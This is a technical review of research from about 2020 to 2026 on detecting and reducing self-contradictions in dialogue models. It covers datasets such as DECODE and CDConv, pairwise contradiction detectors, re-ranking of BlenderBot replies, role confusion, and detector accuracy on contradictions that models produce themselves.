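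Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022), in *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*, later tested the method on generated replies. They used yes-or-no questions about something the chatbot had supposedly just said, such as "Aren't you in South Carolina?" after "Yeah I'm in North Carolina". Using questions of this kind, they trained one copy of the chatbot Blender with the ordinary loss and others with the added penalty, then had each copy produce ten candidate replies per question.

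Among questions with at least one consistent candidate, the penalty, with α set to 10, raised the average share of consistent candidates from 41% to 97% when the right answer was yes, and from 76% to 97% when it was no. But the share of questions for which all ten candidates were contradictory also rose, from almost zero with the ordinary loss to between 6% and 10% with the penalty, depending on α and the type of question. A re-ranker cannot help in those cases because it has no consistent reply to choose. The test was also narrow because the training and test questions had the same form, and it relied on an automatic classifier with an accuracy of about 92% to decide which replies were contradictory. So unlikelihood training can reduce contradictions in generated text, at least for the type of question the model was trained on.

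Neither these methods nor larger models had solved the problem by the end of 2020. Facebook's BlenderBot, one of the largest chatbots of that year with up to 9.4 billion parameters, still contradicted itself. Nie and colleagues noted that the leading chatbots had not successfully used inference classifiers, and that the field had no general way to measure whether consistency was improving. They thought Dialogue NLI was too limited for this purpose because its pairs were partly machine-made and came only from Persona-Chat. They therefore asked people to write contradictions into conversations on many subjects, trained a new detector on the results, and also tried using it for re-ranking.

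## 2020–2021: detecting contradictions in whole conversations

Nie and colleagues named their dataset DECODE, short for dialogue contradiction detection. They gave crowdworkers the opening of a conversation between two people and asked them to add one or two utterances so that the last speaker contradicted themselves. The workers also marked which earlier lines the new one contradicted. The openings came from four existing collections, so they covered much more than the personal facts in Dialogue NLI. In one example, a speaker describes a weekend with old friends, and the other hopes they will all stay in touch. Two lines later the second speaker says, "You should forget about them and go on with your life." A list of personal facts such as pets and professions would not capture this conflict between a hope and a piece of advice.

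The workers wrote 17,713 contradictory conversations, with a limit of 20 per person to keep the writing varied. Three other people checked 6,313 of these. All three saw a contradiction in 4,121 of them (65%), and at most one saw a contradiction in about 15%. Nie and colleagues kept the 4,121 for development and testing and trained on unchecked examples. If the unchecked examples were of similar quality, most readers would reject roughly 15% of the contradictions in the training data.

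Because a classifier also needs examples without a contradiction, the researchers added an equal number of ordinary conversations from the same four collections, matched for length. That gave 27,184 conversations for training and 4,216 for the main test, half of them contradictory. Workers wrote the contradictory endings on request, while the consistent endings came from people who were simply talking, so the two halves differ in more than consistency.

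Three further test sets show whether a detector has learned more than the main test requires:

- In 764 conversations between people and chatbots, half end with a line in which the chatbot contradicts itself. The chatbots included several versions of BlenderBot and models with unlikelihood training, and three people checked every label.
- In 2,079 conversations from the main test, the researchers inserted two unrelated lines between the contradictory utterances. The contradiction remains, but it is further back.
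- They made another 2,011 test conversations from the same contradictory ones by deleting the contradicted lines and keeping the ending. One speaker had said "Oh, disgusting" about a meal of sprouts and liver and later called it delicious. Without the first remark, the second conflicts with nothing that speaker has said.

### Two detectors

Nie and colleagues compared two ways of building a contradiction detector. Both start from RoBERTa, a neural network already trained on a large amount of text, and both output a probability ŷ that the last utterance un is a contradiction. The whole-history detector joins all the earlier utterances into one long text, with a marker before each to show who is speaking, and reads it together with the last utterance:

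ŷ = f([u0, u1, …, un−1], un)

The pairwise detector first collects the set S of earlier utterances by the person or chatbot that spoke last. It scores each of them separately against the last utterance and keeps the highest score:

ŷ = max { g(ui, un) : ui ∈ S }

f and g are the same kind of network, but g learns from pairs of utterances. Each detector reports a contradiction if ŷ is above 0.5. The pairwise detector can also return as evidence every position i whose score g(ui, un) is above a chosen threshold.

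The chatbot that called itself a stay-at-home mom (u3) later said it had no kids yet (u5). Its only other line was a question about the user's job (u1), so S contains u1 and u3. With invented scores of 0.02 for the question and 0.91 for the claim to be a mom, the maximum is 0.91, and the detector reports a contradiction with I = {3}. On the main test, the pairwise detector got both the label and the exact set of evidence right in 80.86% of conversations.

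### High scores from superficial cues

The table gives each detector's accuracy after training on DECODE. Guessing would score 50% on the first and last rows.

| Test set | Whole-history detector | Pairwise detector |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations written by people | 96.85% | 93.19% |
| The contradictions with two unrelated lines inserted | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| The contradictory endings with the contradicted lines deleted | 34.4% | 78.4% |
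| Conversations with chatbots | 70.03% | 84.69% |

The whole-history detector scored higher on the main test, at 96.85%. But when the researchers deleted the lines that the ending contradicted, it still reported a contradiction in 65.6% of conversations.

A detector that used only the final line would give the same verdict before and after the deletion, because that line does not change. The whole-history detector behaves much like this. Its accuracy on the main test implies that it flagged at least 93% of the contradictory conversations before the deletion, so removing the contradiction reversed its verdict in only about a third of them. The pairwise detector reversed its verdict in roughly seven in ten. Some deletions may have left a real conflict behind, but this cannot explain the gap between the detectors, because both read the same conversations.

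Nie and colleagues conclude that the whole-history detector had fitted superficial patterns in the training data. They don't identify the patterns, but their method of collecting the data suggests a source. People asked to write a contradiction may well produce a blunt denial or an abrupt change of attitude, and a network can learn to recognise such lines without comparing them with the rest of the conversation. These cues are just as common in the main test, where they raise the score. They don't help with chatbots, whose contradictions are unintentional, and the whole-history detector's accuracy falls by 27 points there.

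The pairwise detector also reads the final line and can pick up the same cues, which may be why it still raised a false alarm in 21.6% of the altered conversations. But it has fewer opportunities to ignore the earlier text, since each decision concerns just two utterances. It also leaves out the other speaker's lines. When the researchers removed those lines from the whole-history detector's input, that detector's accuracy on chatbot conversations rose from 70.03% to 73.17%, a small part of the gap of nearly 15 points. Most of the pairwise detector's advantage therefore comes from comparing utterances one pair at a time.

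The training data mattered too. A pairwise detector scored 76.54% on the main test when trained on Dialogue NLI and 93.19% when trained on DECODE. That test favours DECODE, because its conversations were collected by the same process as DECODE's training data. The chatbot conversations are a fairer test, and on those the detector scored 75.26% with Dialogue NLI and 84.69% with DECODE. Adding Dialogue NLI and three general inference collections to DECODE lowered the chatbot score slightly, to 83.64%. The choice of starting network also made a difference. BART, another pre-trained network, scored higher than RoBERTa on the main test, at 94.47%, but only 79.19% on the chatbot conversations.

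The 84.69% is the most informative figure in the table, but it applies to the chatbots of 2020. Sato and colleagues later found that a detector trained on DECODE was much less accurate on newer chatbots.

### What the pairwise detector cannot find

The pairwise detector's input leaves out the other speaker's words, so it can't capture meaning that depends on them. For example, when the dancer with the hurt toe is asked about ever having done ballet and answers "No", the input includes the answer but not the question. Nie and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and mention pronouns that refer to something the other person brought up. *CDCONV* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduced a Chinese dataset built partly around such cases.

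Other limits follow from the formula. The detector never checks a line against two earlier lines together. A speaker who says "I only have one pet", then "I have a cat", and finally "My dog is asleep" has contradicted the first two statements combined, but neither one alone. The detector also mishandles retractions. If a speaker names Sydney as Australia's capital, retracts that in the next line, and later says "Canberra", the detector still compares the last answer with the retracted one, and a high score for that pair alone is enough for it to report a contradiction.

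Taking the maximum also makes false alarms more likely as a conversation grows. If each comparison independently has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one across m earlier lines is 1 − 0.98^m, which is about 10% for five lines and 64% for fifty. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but a threshold that works for short chats may still be too low for long ones.

Later systems have tried to compare small pieces of text without losing the context. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) use a large language model to break each reply into separate claims. The model uses the earlier conversation to fill in what pronouns refer to and what the reply takes for granted, then checks the claims one at a time. The researchers found that also giving the checking step the dialogue made it substantially better at detecting contradictions.

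### Three false alarms for every contradiction

In the main test and the chatbot test, half of the conversations end in a contradiction. That makes detectors easy to compare, but contradictions are much rarer in ordinary use, which makes a detector's reports much less reliable. Nie and colleagues therefore also ran their detectors on every line the chatbots had produced in the 764 conversations. These conversations contain 8,933 utterances, of which 381 are contradictions. A program that never reported a contradiction would be useless, yet it would classify 95.73% of the utterances correctly.

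Two other measures are more helpful here. Recall is the share of real contradictions that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The pairwise detector had a recall of 74.28% and a precision of 23.94%, which translates into the following counts:

- It found 0.7428 × 381 = 283 contradictions and missed 98.
- Those 283 made up 23.94% of its flags, so it flagged 283 / 0.2394 = 1,182 lines in total.
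- The other 899 flags were false alarms, or about 3.2 for every contradiction it found.

A detector with 84.69% accuracy on the balanced test can still be wrong about three quarters of its flags when consistent utterances far outnumber contradictions. Suppose it also found 74.28% of the contradictions in the balanced test. Its accuracy there would then imply false alarms on only about 5% of the consistent endings. But 5% of the 8,552 utterances that are not contradictions is about 430, which is already more than the 283 contradictions it found.

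Rarity is only part of the explanation. The detector raised 899 false alarms rather than 430, so it made mistakes more often on these lines than on the endings in the balanced test. The true rate is higher still, since the 8,552 utterances appear to include the human speakers' lines, which the detector did not judge. Some of the extra alarms are probably disputable, because the 381 contradictions seem to be only those that all three checkers accepted. The detector also flagged 44.3% of the lines that only one checker considered contradictory and 46.3% of those that two did, and these apparently count as false alarms. The whole-history detector did worse on both measures, with a recall of 50.13% and a precision of 17.05%, or nearly five false alarms for each contradiction it caught.

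Such a detector is more useful when false alarms do little harm. If a chatbot has twenty possible replies, wrongly discarding a few matters little, and Nie and colleagues suggest using the detector for this kind of strict blocking. It would be much less suitable for warning users, since three out of four warnings would be wrong.

The detector can also help compare chatbots. Across the types of chatbot in the study, its average score rose with the share of lines that people marked as contradictions, with a correlation of 0.81. But the average scores ranged from roughly 0.15 to 0.5, while people marked only about 4% to 12% of the lines. The scores rank the chatbots roughly correctly, but they are much too high as estimates of how often each one contradicts itself.

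### Re-ranking BlenderBot's replies

Nie and colleagues also tried re-ranking, as Welleck and colleagues had, but on a chatbot that writes its own replies, a 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot. At points in earlier conversations where BlenderBot had replied to a person, they had it write new candidate replies and used the pairwise detector to choose among them.

The candidate replies came from beam search and top-k sampling. Beam search builds several replies in parallel and keeps the ten most probable. Top-k sampling draws each word at random from the 40 most probable. For comparison, the researchers also tried sample-and-rank, which doesn't use the detector. It samples 20 complete replies and picks the one to which BlenderBot assigns the highest probability.

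They ran the test on two sets of conversations. The first contains 76 points where BlenderBot had contradicted itself when using beam search, and the second adds 100 points where it had not. The table shows the percentage of new replies that the detector flagged and the percentage that human judges considered contradictory.

| Method | Detector, 76 points | Human judges, 76 points | Detector, 176 points | Human judges, 176 points |
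|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 69.7% | 84.2% | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Beam search, re-ranked | 46.1% | 55.3% | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| Top-k sampling | 42.1% | 69.7% | 29.0% | 31.8% |
| Top-k sampling, re-ranked | 2.6% | 39.5% | 1.1% | 25.6% |
| Sample-and-rank | 39.5% | 55.3% | 29.6% | 29.0% |

Re-ranking nearly eliminated the contradictions that the detector found in top-k samples. On the larger set of 176 replies, the share it flagged fell from 29.0% to 1.1%, but the share that human judges found contradictory fell only from 31.8% to 25.6%. The judges saw a larger improvement on the 76 harder points, from 69.7% to 39.5%, but they still found many contradictions there after the detector had passed nearly all the replies. The statistical evidence for that improvement is moderate, with a p-value of 0.051 when two of the three judges had to call a reply contradictory and 0.023 when all three did.

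Re-ranking helped less with beam search, even by the detector's count. The ten candidates tended to be slight rewordings of each other, so if the best one contradicted an earlier line, most of the others did too. On the 76 points, human judges found contradictions 55.3% of the time with both re-ranked beam search and sample-and-rank, which needs no detector.

Nie and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on the larger set to the 100 added points, where there was little to improve, but this explains only part of the difference. On the 76 points, re-ranking top-k samples reduced the number of contradictory replies by 20 to 24, depending on how split verdicts are counted. If re-ranking had made no difference at the other 100 points, the contradiction rate over all 176 would have fallen by 11 to 14 percentage points, but it fell by only 6.2. Re-ranking may have introduced some new contradictions,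 for instance by replacing good replies with worse ones because of false alarms. The judging may also have differed between the two sets.

### Why the detector overrates its own choices

Nie and colleagues warn that the detector's figures after re-ranking are too optimistic, because the same detector chose the replies and then scored them. An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose BlenderBot writes 100 candidate replies in a difficult conversation, 60 of them contradictory, and the detector flags 75% of the contradictory replies and 20% of the consistent ones.

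| | Contradictory | Consistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 8 | 53 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 32 | 47 |
| All candidates | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Before re-ranking, the detector reports a contradiction rate of 53%, close to the true rate of 60%. Re-ranking then picks one of the 47 unflagged candidates. If the detector scores that reply again, it will find no contradiction, so its measured rate drops to zero. In fact, 15 of the 47 are contradictions, so re-ranking has lowered the true rate from 60% to about 32%. The detector cannot measure the contradictions that remain because they are the ones it missed.

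The same problem occurs in machine translation. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They had a model produce 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence and used COMET, an automatic quality measure, to choose among them. The average COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38, but the score on a simpler measure, which counts the character sequences a translation shares with a human one, fell from 43.23 to 39.75. They found similar distortions when they compared COMET with human ratings.

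Switching to a different measure for the final evaluation is not always enough. Pombal and colleagues found that selecting translations with one measure also inflated their scores on other measures that tend to agree with it. A second contradiction detector trained on DECODE would probably share many of the first one's errors and so overrate the same replies. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) takes more precautions, selecting with one measure, evaluating with five others and adding human ratings for one language pair. For BlenderBot, the human judges' figures are the most reliable.

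Even those figures don't show how often BlenderBot contradicts itself in normal use. The researchers chose the 76 points, which make up 43% of the larger set, because BlenderBot had contradicted itself there. In some of the original conversations, they had also told people to goad the chatbots into contradictions. An estimate of the normal rate would have to come from conversations that nobody had selected for their contradictions. The selection also affects comparisons between methods, because almost any new way of generating a reply will look like an improvement if the original reply was chosen because it was a contradiction. On the 76 points, human judges found contradictions in 84.2% of the beam search replies but only 69.7% of the top-k samples, though neither method used the detector. The effect of re-ranking is therefore the difference between top-k sampling with and without it.

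## 2021–2024: the contradictions chatbots actually produce

People deliberately wrote most of the contradictions in DECODE. From 2021 onwards, researchers turned to the contradictions that chatbots produce themselves. Most replies in an ordinary conversation are consistent, which makes these contradictions hard to collect, so researchers looked for ways to provoke them. They collected thousands of examples this way, but these are weak evidence of how often a chatbot contradicts itself unprovoked.

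### Contradictions in ordinary conversations

Zheng and colleagues began by reading 200 conversations between people and two Chinese chatbots, EVA and PLATO. Each conversation had about 30 turns (a turn is one user message and one reply) and roughly one contradiction. In 54% of the contradictions, the reply conflicted with the history of the conversation. Another 18% were role confusion, in which the chatbot speaks as if it were the other speaker, and 16% were conflicts within a single reply, such as answering a question about children with "No, I only have a daughter." Most of the rest conflicted with facts or with the time of the chat, and they left these out of their dataset. Their three categories are still in use, for instance in the survey of earlier work in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026).

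Studies of English chatbots found similar rates. In *Addressing Inquiries about History*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had students chat naturally with four chatbots, and annotators found an average of 0.5 contradictions per conversation of about 15 turns. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, and trained annotators marked self-contradictions in about 5% of the replies. A typical conversation had about 15 replies, so if each had an independent 5% chance of being a contradiction, the chance of at least one would be about 54% (1 − 0.95^15).

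Role confusion is easiest to recognise when a reply would make more sense coming from the user. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a chatbot says it is in the third year of junior high school and asks which year the user is in. The user writes only "Emm", and the chatbot says, "Older than you, I'm in the third year of senior high". It has answered its own question as if it were the user, contradicting what it said about itself.

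In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) measured this failure in a fantasy role-playing game where each speaker has an assigned character. Their version of BlenderBot mistook its identity in about 6.5% of utterances, which affected 35% of conversations. The rate for human players was 1.3%. In one case, the chatbot was playing a guest talking to a thief, but it said, "I am your thief! I am here to steal from you!" When it had to name its own character, it gave "thief" a probability of 0.39 and "guest" 0.23.

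BlenderBot could read only the last 128 word fragments, so Shuster and colleagues extended this to 1,024, enough to hold the whole conversation and the character descriptions. The error rate rose slightly, to 7.4%, so a short memory was not the main cause. They then trained a classifier to recognise which character was speaking. When they used it to steer BlenderBot's choice of words as it wrote each reply, the rate fell to 4.3%, but using it for unlikelihood training raised the rate to between 7.1% and 10.5%.

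### How the user's question changes what a reply means

Nie and colleagues' pairwise detector compares a chatbot's last reply with its earlier ones, without the user's messages. Zheng and colleagues give two examples where this goes wrong. In one, a user asks a chatbot whether it likes noodles, and it says, "I love to eat rice!" The user asks, "Don't you like noodles?" and it answers, "I dislike!" The two replies seem to conflict when read without the questions, but they don't, because the second is about noodles.

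In the other example, a user asks which animals the chatbot likes, and it answers, "Dogs, cats". When the user asks which animals it dislikes, it says it dislikes cats and likes all the others. The two answers plainly contradict each other, but a detector that reads only the replies would miss this, because "Dogs, cats" is a statement about liking only when read with the question.

To measure how much the questions matter, Zheng and colleagues trained detectors on their dataset, CDConv, which contains 11,660 two-turn conversations. Of these, 4,351 end in a contradiction, so a program that never reported one would be right 63% of the time. A detector based on RoBERTa scored 75.7% when given only the chatbot's two replies and 78.6% when given the whole conversation. The best detector scored 80.4% by using a separate classifier for each category of contradiction, each of which received only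 as much of the conversation as its category required.

In Nie and colleagues' tests, giving a detector the whole history made it less accurate on chatbot conversations. CDConv's results may differ because its conversations are only four utterances long and chatbots wrote both the contradictory and the consistent endings, which leaves a detector fewer superficial cues.

Even the best detector handled some kinds of contradiction much better than others. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, was 0.71 for conflicts with the history, 0.48 for role confusion and 0.33 for conflicts within a reply. Some of its mistakes came from a lack of simple reasoning. One chatbot said that it worked two or three hours a day and then gave its hours as 8.30 am to 6.30 pm. The detector missed this contradiction because noticing it requires subtracting one time from the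 other.

### Asking a chatbot about what it has said

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested chatbots' consistency by automatically asking them about their earlier statements. Two chatbots talk to each other. After each utterance from the chatbot under test, a program looks for a name, place, date or similar item and writes a question about it. For example, it turns "I would love to visit New York next year" into "Where would you like to visit next year?" The chatbot answers, and a judge compares the answer with the original statement. The main conversation then continues without the question and answer.

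Human judges found contradictions in 24.3% of Plato's answers, 37.8% of DialoGPT's, 41.0% of DialoFlow's and 44.1% of Blender's. That is 1.69 contradictions per conversation, more than three times as many as in the students' natural chats. Three experts who separately tried to make the chatbots contradict themselves ranked them in the same order.

An automatic judge ranked the four chatbots in the same order as the experts, although its individual verdicts were often wrong (F1 score of 0.655 against the human judgments). A random ordering would match the experts' one time in 24, so the agreement is encouraging but not conclusive.

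The ranking also depends on counting contradictions per question. The program can ask a question only if the chatbot has mentioned something specific, so a chatbot that says little about itself has few opportunities to contradict itself. Blender received 6.4 questions per conversation and DialoGPT 2.1. By the automatic judge's count, DialoGPT contradicted itself about 0.7 times per conversation and Plato about 1.4 times, which reverses their order.

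Zheng and colleagues tried a wider range of ways to provoke contradictions when they built CDConv. They took a first message from a collection of human chats and let the chatbot reply. A program then supplied the user's second message using one of eight methods, and the chatbot replied again. Annotators discarded conversations that were not fluent and judged the final reply in the rest. The table gives the percentage of final replies that showed role confusion or conflicted with the history.

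| The user's second message | EVA: role confusion | EVA: conflict with history | PLATO: role confusion | PLATO: conflict with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short, empty remark | 14% | 4% | 27% | 3% |
| A question about the chatbot's first reply | 2% | 31% | 10% | 17% |
| A question about the user's first message | 6% | 31% | 12% | 22% |
| The same, usually starting with "Do you know" | 0% | 62% | 3% | 43% |
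| The first question, reworded | 1% | 24% | 7% | 21% |
| The first question with a synonym | 0% | 25% | 5% | 18% |
| The first question with an antonym | 1% | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| The first question, negated | 1% | 28% | 4% | 15% |

When the program reworded questions by translating them from Chinese into English and back, the chatbots contradicted themselves in more than a fifth of cases. Replacing one word with a synonym produced contradictions about as often. One chatbot said it had eaten breakfast and was nearly at the office, but when the user asked again with a different word for breakfast, it said it had not eaten yet. Vinyals and Le saw the same weakness in 2015, when their chatbot gave different answers to two questions about its job.

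A short remark such as "Emm" mainly caused role confusion. This makes sense because such a remark gives the chatbot almost nothing to answer, and the last message with any content is its own. PLATO was more prone to role confusion than EVA, which more often contradicted the conversation history. Zheng and colleagues suggest that differences in design and training data explain this, but they did not test it.

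The highest figures in the table, 62% and 43%, probably overstate how often the chatbots contradicted *themselves*. In the example for this method, the user says that chrysanthemums bloom in autumn, and the chatbot agrees that they are beautiful and calls autumn its lucky season. When the user then asks if it knows when chrysanthemums bloom, it says that it doesn't. The chatbot fails to recall what the user said, but it had never claimed to know the answer. The figures for questions about the chatbot's own reply, 31% and 17%, are a better guide to self-contradiction.

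Zheng and colleagues did not include an ordinary second message for comparison, so the table does not show exactly how much each method adds. But all eight methods produced contradictions far more often than the roughly one per 30 turns in the conversations the researchers had read. Some of the methods also differ from normal use. For example, annotators found that 39% of the questions with antonyms were not fluent.

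### Lists of candidate replies

Re-ranking works only if at least one candidate reply is consistent, so in 2022 Sato and colleagues analysed whole lists of ten candidates. They used the yes-or-no questions described earlier, where the consistent answer was sometimes yes and sometimes no.

They calculated two figures for each model:

- Certainty is the share of lists that contain at least one consistent candidate.
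- Variety is the average share of consistent candidates in those lists, ignoring lists that have none.

Suppose a chatbot produces three lists of ten candidates, with ten, four and zero consistent candidates. Its Certainty is 2/3, because two of the three lists have at least one consistent candidate. Its Variety is (1.0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7, the average share of consistent candidates in those two lists. Multiplying Certainty by Variety gives about 0.47, the share of all 30 candidates that are consistent.

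The next table shows results for the questions whose consistent answer is no. The last column is the product of the first two. Diverse beam search modifies beam search to favor candidates that differ from one another, and nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the most probable ones.

| Chatbot and method | Certainty | Variety | Consistent share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blender 3B, beam search | 77% | 74% | 57% |
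| Blender 3B, diverse beam search | 98% | 48% | 47% |
| Blender 3B, nucleus sampling | 99% | 46% | 46% |
| DialoGPT 345M, beam search | 92% | 67% | 61% |

With ordinary beam search, 23% of Blender's lists contained ten contradictions, so even a perfect detector could not have helped.

Nucleus sampling nearly always produced at least one consistent candidate, but random guessing would too. A program that chose each of ten yes-or-no answers by coin toss would have a Certainty of 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%, and a Variety of about 50%. Blender's sampled answers to these questions were therefore no better than guesses. It did better when the consistent answer was yes, with a Variety of 76%, but this may only mean that it tends to agree.

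A wider beam has a similar effect. When Sato and colleagues had DialoGPT generate 40 candidates instead of ten, every list had at least one consistent reply, but Variety on questions whose answer was no fell to 58%. A chatbot's reply must also be relevant and interesting, and if few candidates are consistent, the best consistent one may be dull.

These comparisons are weakened because the methods were tested on different sets of questions. Sato and colleagues dropped a question if any of the ten candidates was neither a clear yes nor a clear no. For the questions in the table, this left 1,403 of 2,000 for Blender with beam search but only 684 with nucleus sampling.

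### Follow-up questions

People rarely ask someone to confirm what that person just said, but they often ask follow-up questions, which seek more detail about something the person mentioned. Sato and colleagues therefore used follow-up questions for their 2024 dataset. They had examined 50 of the chatbot contradictions that Nie and colleagues collected, and 25 were answers to such questions.

To find such questions automatically, they used a language model to estimate how much a question depends on an earlier remark. If uq is the utterance containing the question, r is the remark and C is the conversation before the question, the score is

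FQness = P(uq | C without the utterances between r and uq) / P(uq | C without r)

In the ballet conversation, r is "I hurt my toe doing ballet" and uq includes "Do you do ballet practice often?" The lines between them are about how much the toe hurts, and the question still sounds natural without them, so the numerator stays high. Deleting r removes the only mention of ballet, which makes the question surprising and the denominator small. If the probabilities were, for example, 0.0004 and 0.00001, the score would be 40. A question about lunch would be about equally unlikely in both versions, so its score would be close to 1.

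Sato and colleagues tested the score on seven chatbots before building the dataset. They compared the highest-scoring conversations with randomly chosen ones that also ended in a question, and had ten people judge each reply. When the remark came three utterances before the question, at least four judges saw a contradiction in 6.1% of replies to the high-scoring conversations and 1.4% of replies to the random ones. When the remark came immediately before the question, the figures were 3.3% and 1.6%. Follow-up questions seem to provoke contradictions, especially when they refer to a remark further back in the conversation.

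For the dataset, they took 4,350 high-scoring conversations from about 59,000 and collected replies from eight models: two versions of Plato, four of BlenderBot, Opt-66B and ChatGPT. Three judges marked 10,503 replies as contradictory by majority vote and 17,271 as consistent by unanimous vote. The remaining replies, roughly 7,000, apparently had one vote for contradiction and belong to neither group.

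About 30% of the replies the models wrote for the dataset are contradictory, but this is not how often the models normally contradict themselves, because Sato and colleagues picked likely contradictions from each model's 100 candidates. In the earlier test, where they kept the most probable candidate instead, far fewer replies looked contradictory to several judges.

Only 113 of ChatGPT's replies (about 2.6%) were contradictory, compared with between 1,074 (Plato-2) and 1,956 (BlenderBot 2) for the other models. This is good evidence that ChatGPT was more consistent on these questions, since the selection should have exposed any contradictions among its candidates. But the size of the gap is hard to interpret, because ChatGPT's 100 candidates may have been nearly identical, which would have given the detector less to choose from than it had with models whose candidates varied more.

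Size alone does not explain the differences among the older models. BlenderBot 3 produced fewer contradictions with 30 billion parameters (1,160) than with 3 billion (1,860), but Opt-66B, with 66 billion, produced 1,497, more than the larger BlenderBot 3 and either version of Plato.

### Small effects of wording

With several thousand conversations, each answered by all eight models, Sato and colleagues could also check whether particular kinds of question led to more contradictions. They found three features with a statistically significant effect:

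| Feature of the utterance with the question | Contradictory replies out of 8, with the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no question phrased as a statement | 2.77 | 2.41 |
| The word "how" | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| A plain statement of fact alongside the question | 2.49 | 2.36 |

Some yes-or-no questions are phrased as statements, such as "So you went by train?" Sato and colleagues suggest that models fail to recognise these as requests to repeat earlier information. Such questions do lead to more contradictions, but only about one extra for every three conversations answered by all eight models. The figure is one for every five with "how" questions and one for every eight with statements of fact. A program labelled the statements and the statement-like questions with about 80% accuracy on its own test data, so labelling errors may have hidden part of the effect. None of these features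 is strong enough to predict whether a given reply will be a contradiction.

They explain the effect of statements by suggesting that a model may take over its partner's information as its own. Plato-2's reply about enjoying the "cold rain" fits this explanation, since only its partner had had rain. Li, Zhang and colleagues report a similar exchange, in which Plato said that it had no dog and then, after its partner mentioned having three, replied that it had three dogs too. However, a difference of 0.13 replies out of eight is weak evidence for the explanation. Shuster and colleagues' role-playing experiment supports it more directly, because annotators marked the cases in which the chatbot took on its partner's identity.

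### Conflicts within a reply and disputed contradictions

Contradictions made by models also look different from those written by people. In one of Sato and colleagues' examples, a speaker is planning a trip to a new place, and the partner asks what attracted them to it. Opt-66B, replying as the traveller, says they have already visited the place and enjoyed it, then adds that it is in a country they have never been to. The two claims conflict with each other, and the first also conflicts with the place being new.

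One of the researchers checked 50 contradictory replies from each model for this kind of intra-utterance inconsistency. The seven older models had between 4 and 12 cases each, or 48 out of 350. ChatGPT had none, though with a sample of 50 its true rate could be as high as about 6%. A sample of 200 contradictions from DECODE also had none. People wrote those on request, and someone asked to contradict an earlier line has no reason to contradict the new line as well.

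People also disagreed more about the models' contradictions. Among replies in which at least one of the three judges saw a contradiction, all three saw one in 78.4% of the human-written replies but only 30.4% of the model-written ones. Sato and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous replies, such as Plato-2's remark about being called back for an interview.

The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. Nearly all the human-written endings were meant to be contradictions, whereas many of the models' replies were consistent, and judges will sometimes object to a consistent reply by mistake. If each judge wrongly objects to 5% of consistent replies, about 13.5% of those replies will get exactly one vote, even though they aren't ambiguous. Comparing only replies with at least two votes avoids most of this problem. By that measure, all three judges agreed on about 51% of the model-written contradictions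 and at least 78.4% of the human-written ones, which is still a considerable difference.

Judges also disagree about replies from ordinary conversations. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) used 1,634 chatbot replies that two annotators had labelled independently. Each annotator marked about 100 replies as self-contradictions on average, but their F1 agreement of 0.443 implies that they agreed on only about 45. The measured rate of contradiction therefore depends heavily on how many judges have to agree.

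Newer benchmarks sometimes produce subtle contradictions on purpose. *RankJudge* (2026) has a language model write conversations in which an assistant contradicts an earlier claim without obviously reversing it, for instance by changing "primary factor" to "one of several factors". These contradictions are harder to detect than blunt denials, but because they are deliberately written, they again may not resemble the ones chatbots produce on their own. Whether they are contradictions at all can also be disputed. A primary factor can be one of several, so the two descriptions conflict only if the first implied that the other factors hardly mattered.

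### Training detectors on models' contradictions

If models contradict themselves differently from people, a detector trained on human-written examples may miss many of the models' contradictions. Sato and colleagues trained one RoBERTa detector on DECODE and others on their new dataset. Each training set had 8,023 contradictory and 8,023 consistent replies. When they tested a detector on replies from one model, they removed all of that model's replies from the training data. Random guessing would score 50% on every test set below.

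| Test set | Trained on human-written contradictions | Trained on models' contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written contradictions from DECODE | 95.2% | 84.2% |
| Replies in the new dataset, by model | 54.0% to 65.5% | 69.0% to 80.0% |
| Replies to questions from two other collections, by model | 52% to 68% | 64% to 82% |
| Nie and colleagues' conversations with chatbots | 74.9% | 78.7% |

The detector trained on human-written cases did little better than guessing on some models, scoring 54% on BlenderBot 2. The detectors trained on models' contradictions did better on all eight models, and also on conversations from other sources. They were particularly good at finding disputed cases. Of the 1,377 contradictions that only they caught, 51.3% had just two votes out of three, compared with 43.3% of those that both kinds of detector found.

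However, the way Sato and colleagues chose the replies puts the detector trained on DECODE at an unfair disadvantage. They used another detector trained on DECODE to pick replies that looked like contradictions, so the consistent replies in the test set are often ones that such a detector tends to misclassify. They selected the replies from the two other collections in the same way, so those have the same problem.

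Nie and colleagues' conversations with chatbots were not selected in this way, and training on models' contradictions gave an advantage of only 3.8 percentage points on them. A detector trained on all of DECODE, about twice as much data, scored 82.9%, higher than the detector trained on models' contradictions. Sato and colleagues suggest that the DECODE detector benefited because both DECODE and these conversations include people meeting for the first time. The lack of selection could also explain the result.

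Selection cannot explain the whole difference, though. Sato and colleagues trained another detector on four general and conversational inference collections, without DECODE, and it scored between 60% and 72% on the new dataset. It did better than the detector trained on DECODE but worse than those trained on models' contradictions, which scored 69% to 80%. Real examples from chatbots do seem to help, but less than the main comparison suggests.

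Finch, Paek and Choi's replies are a harder test because they come from ordinary conversations, in which contradictions are rare. The detector trained on DECODE flagged 215 of the 1,634 replies, about twice as many as a human annotator did, and its F1 score against the annotators was 0.311. ChatGPT, told to look for self-contradictions, scored 0.207. Both scores are low, but the two annotators' agreement with each other was not much higher, at 0.443.

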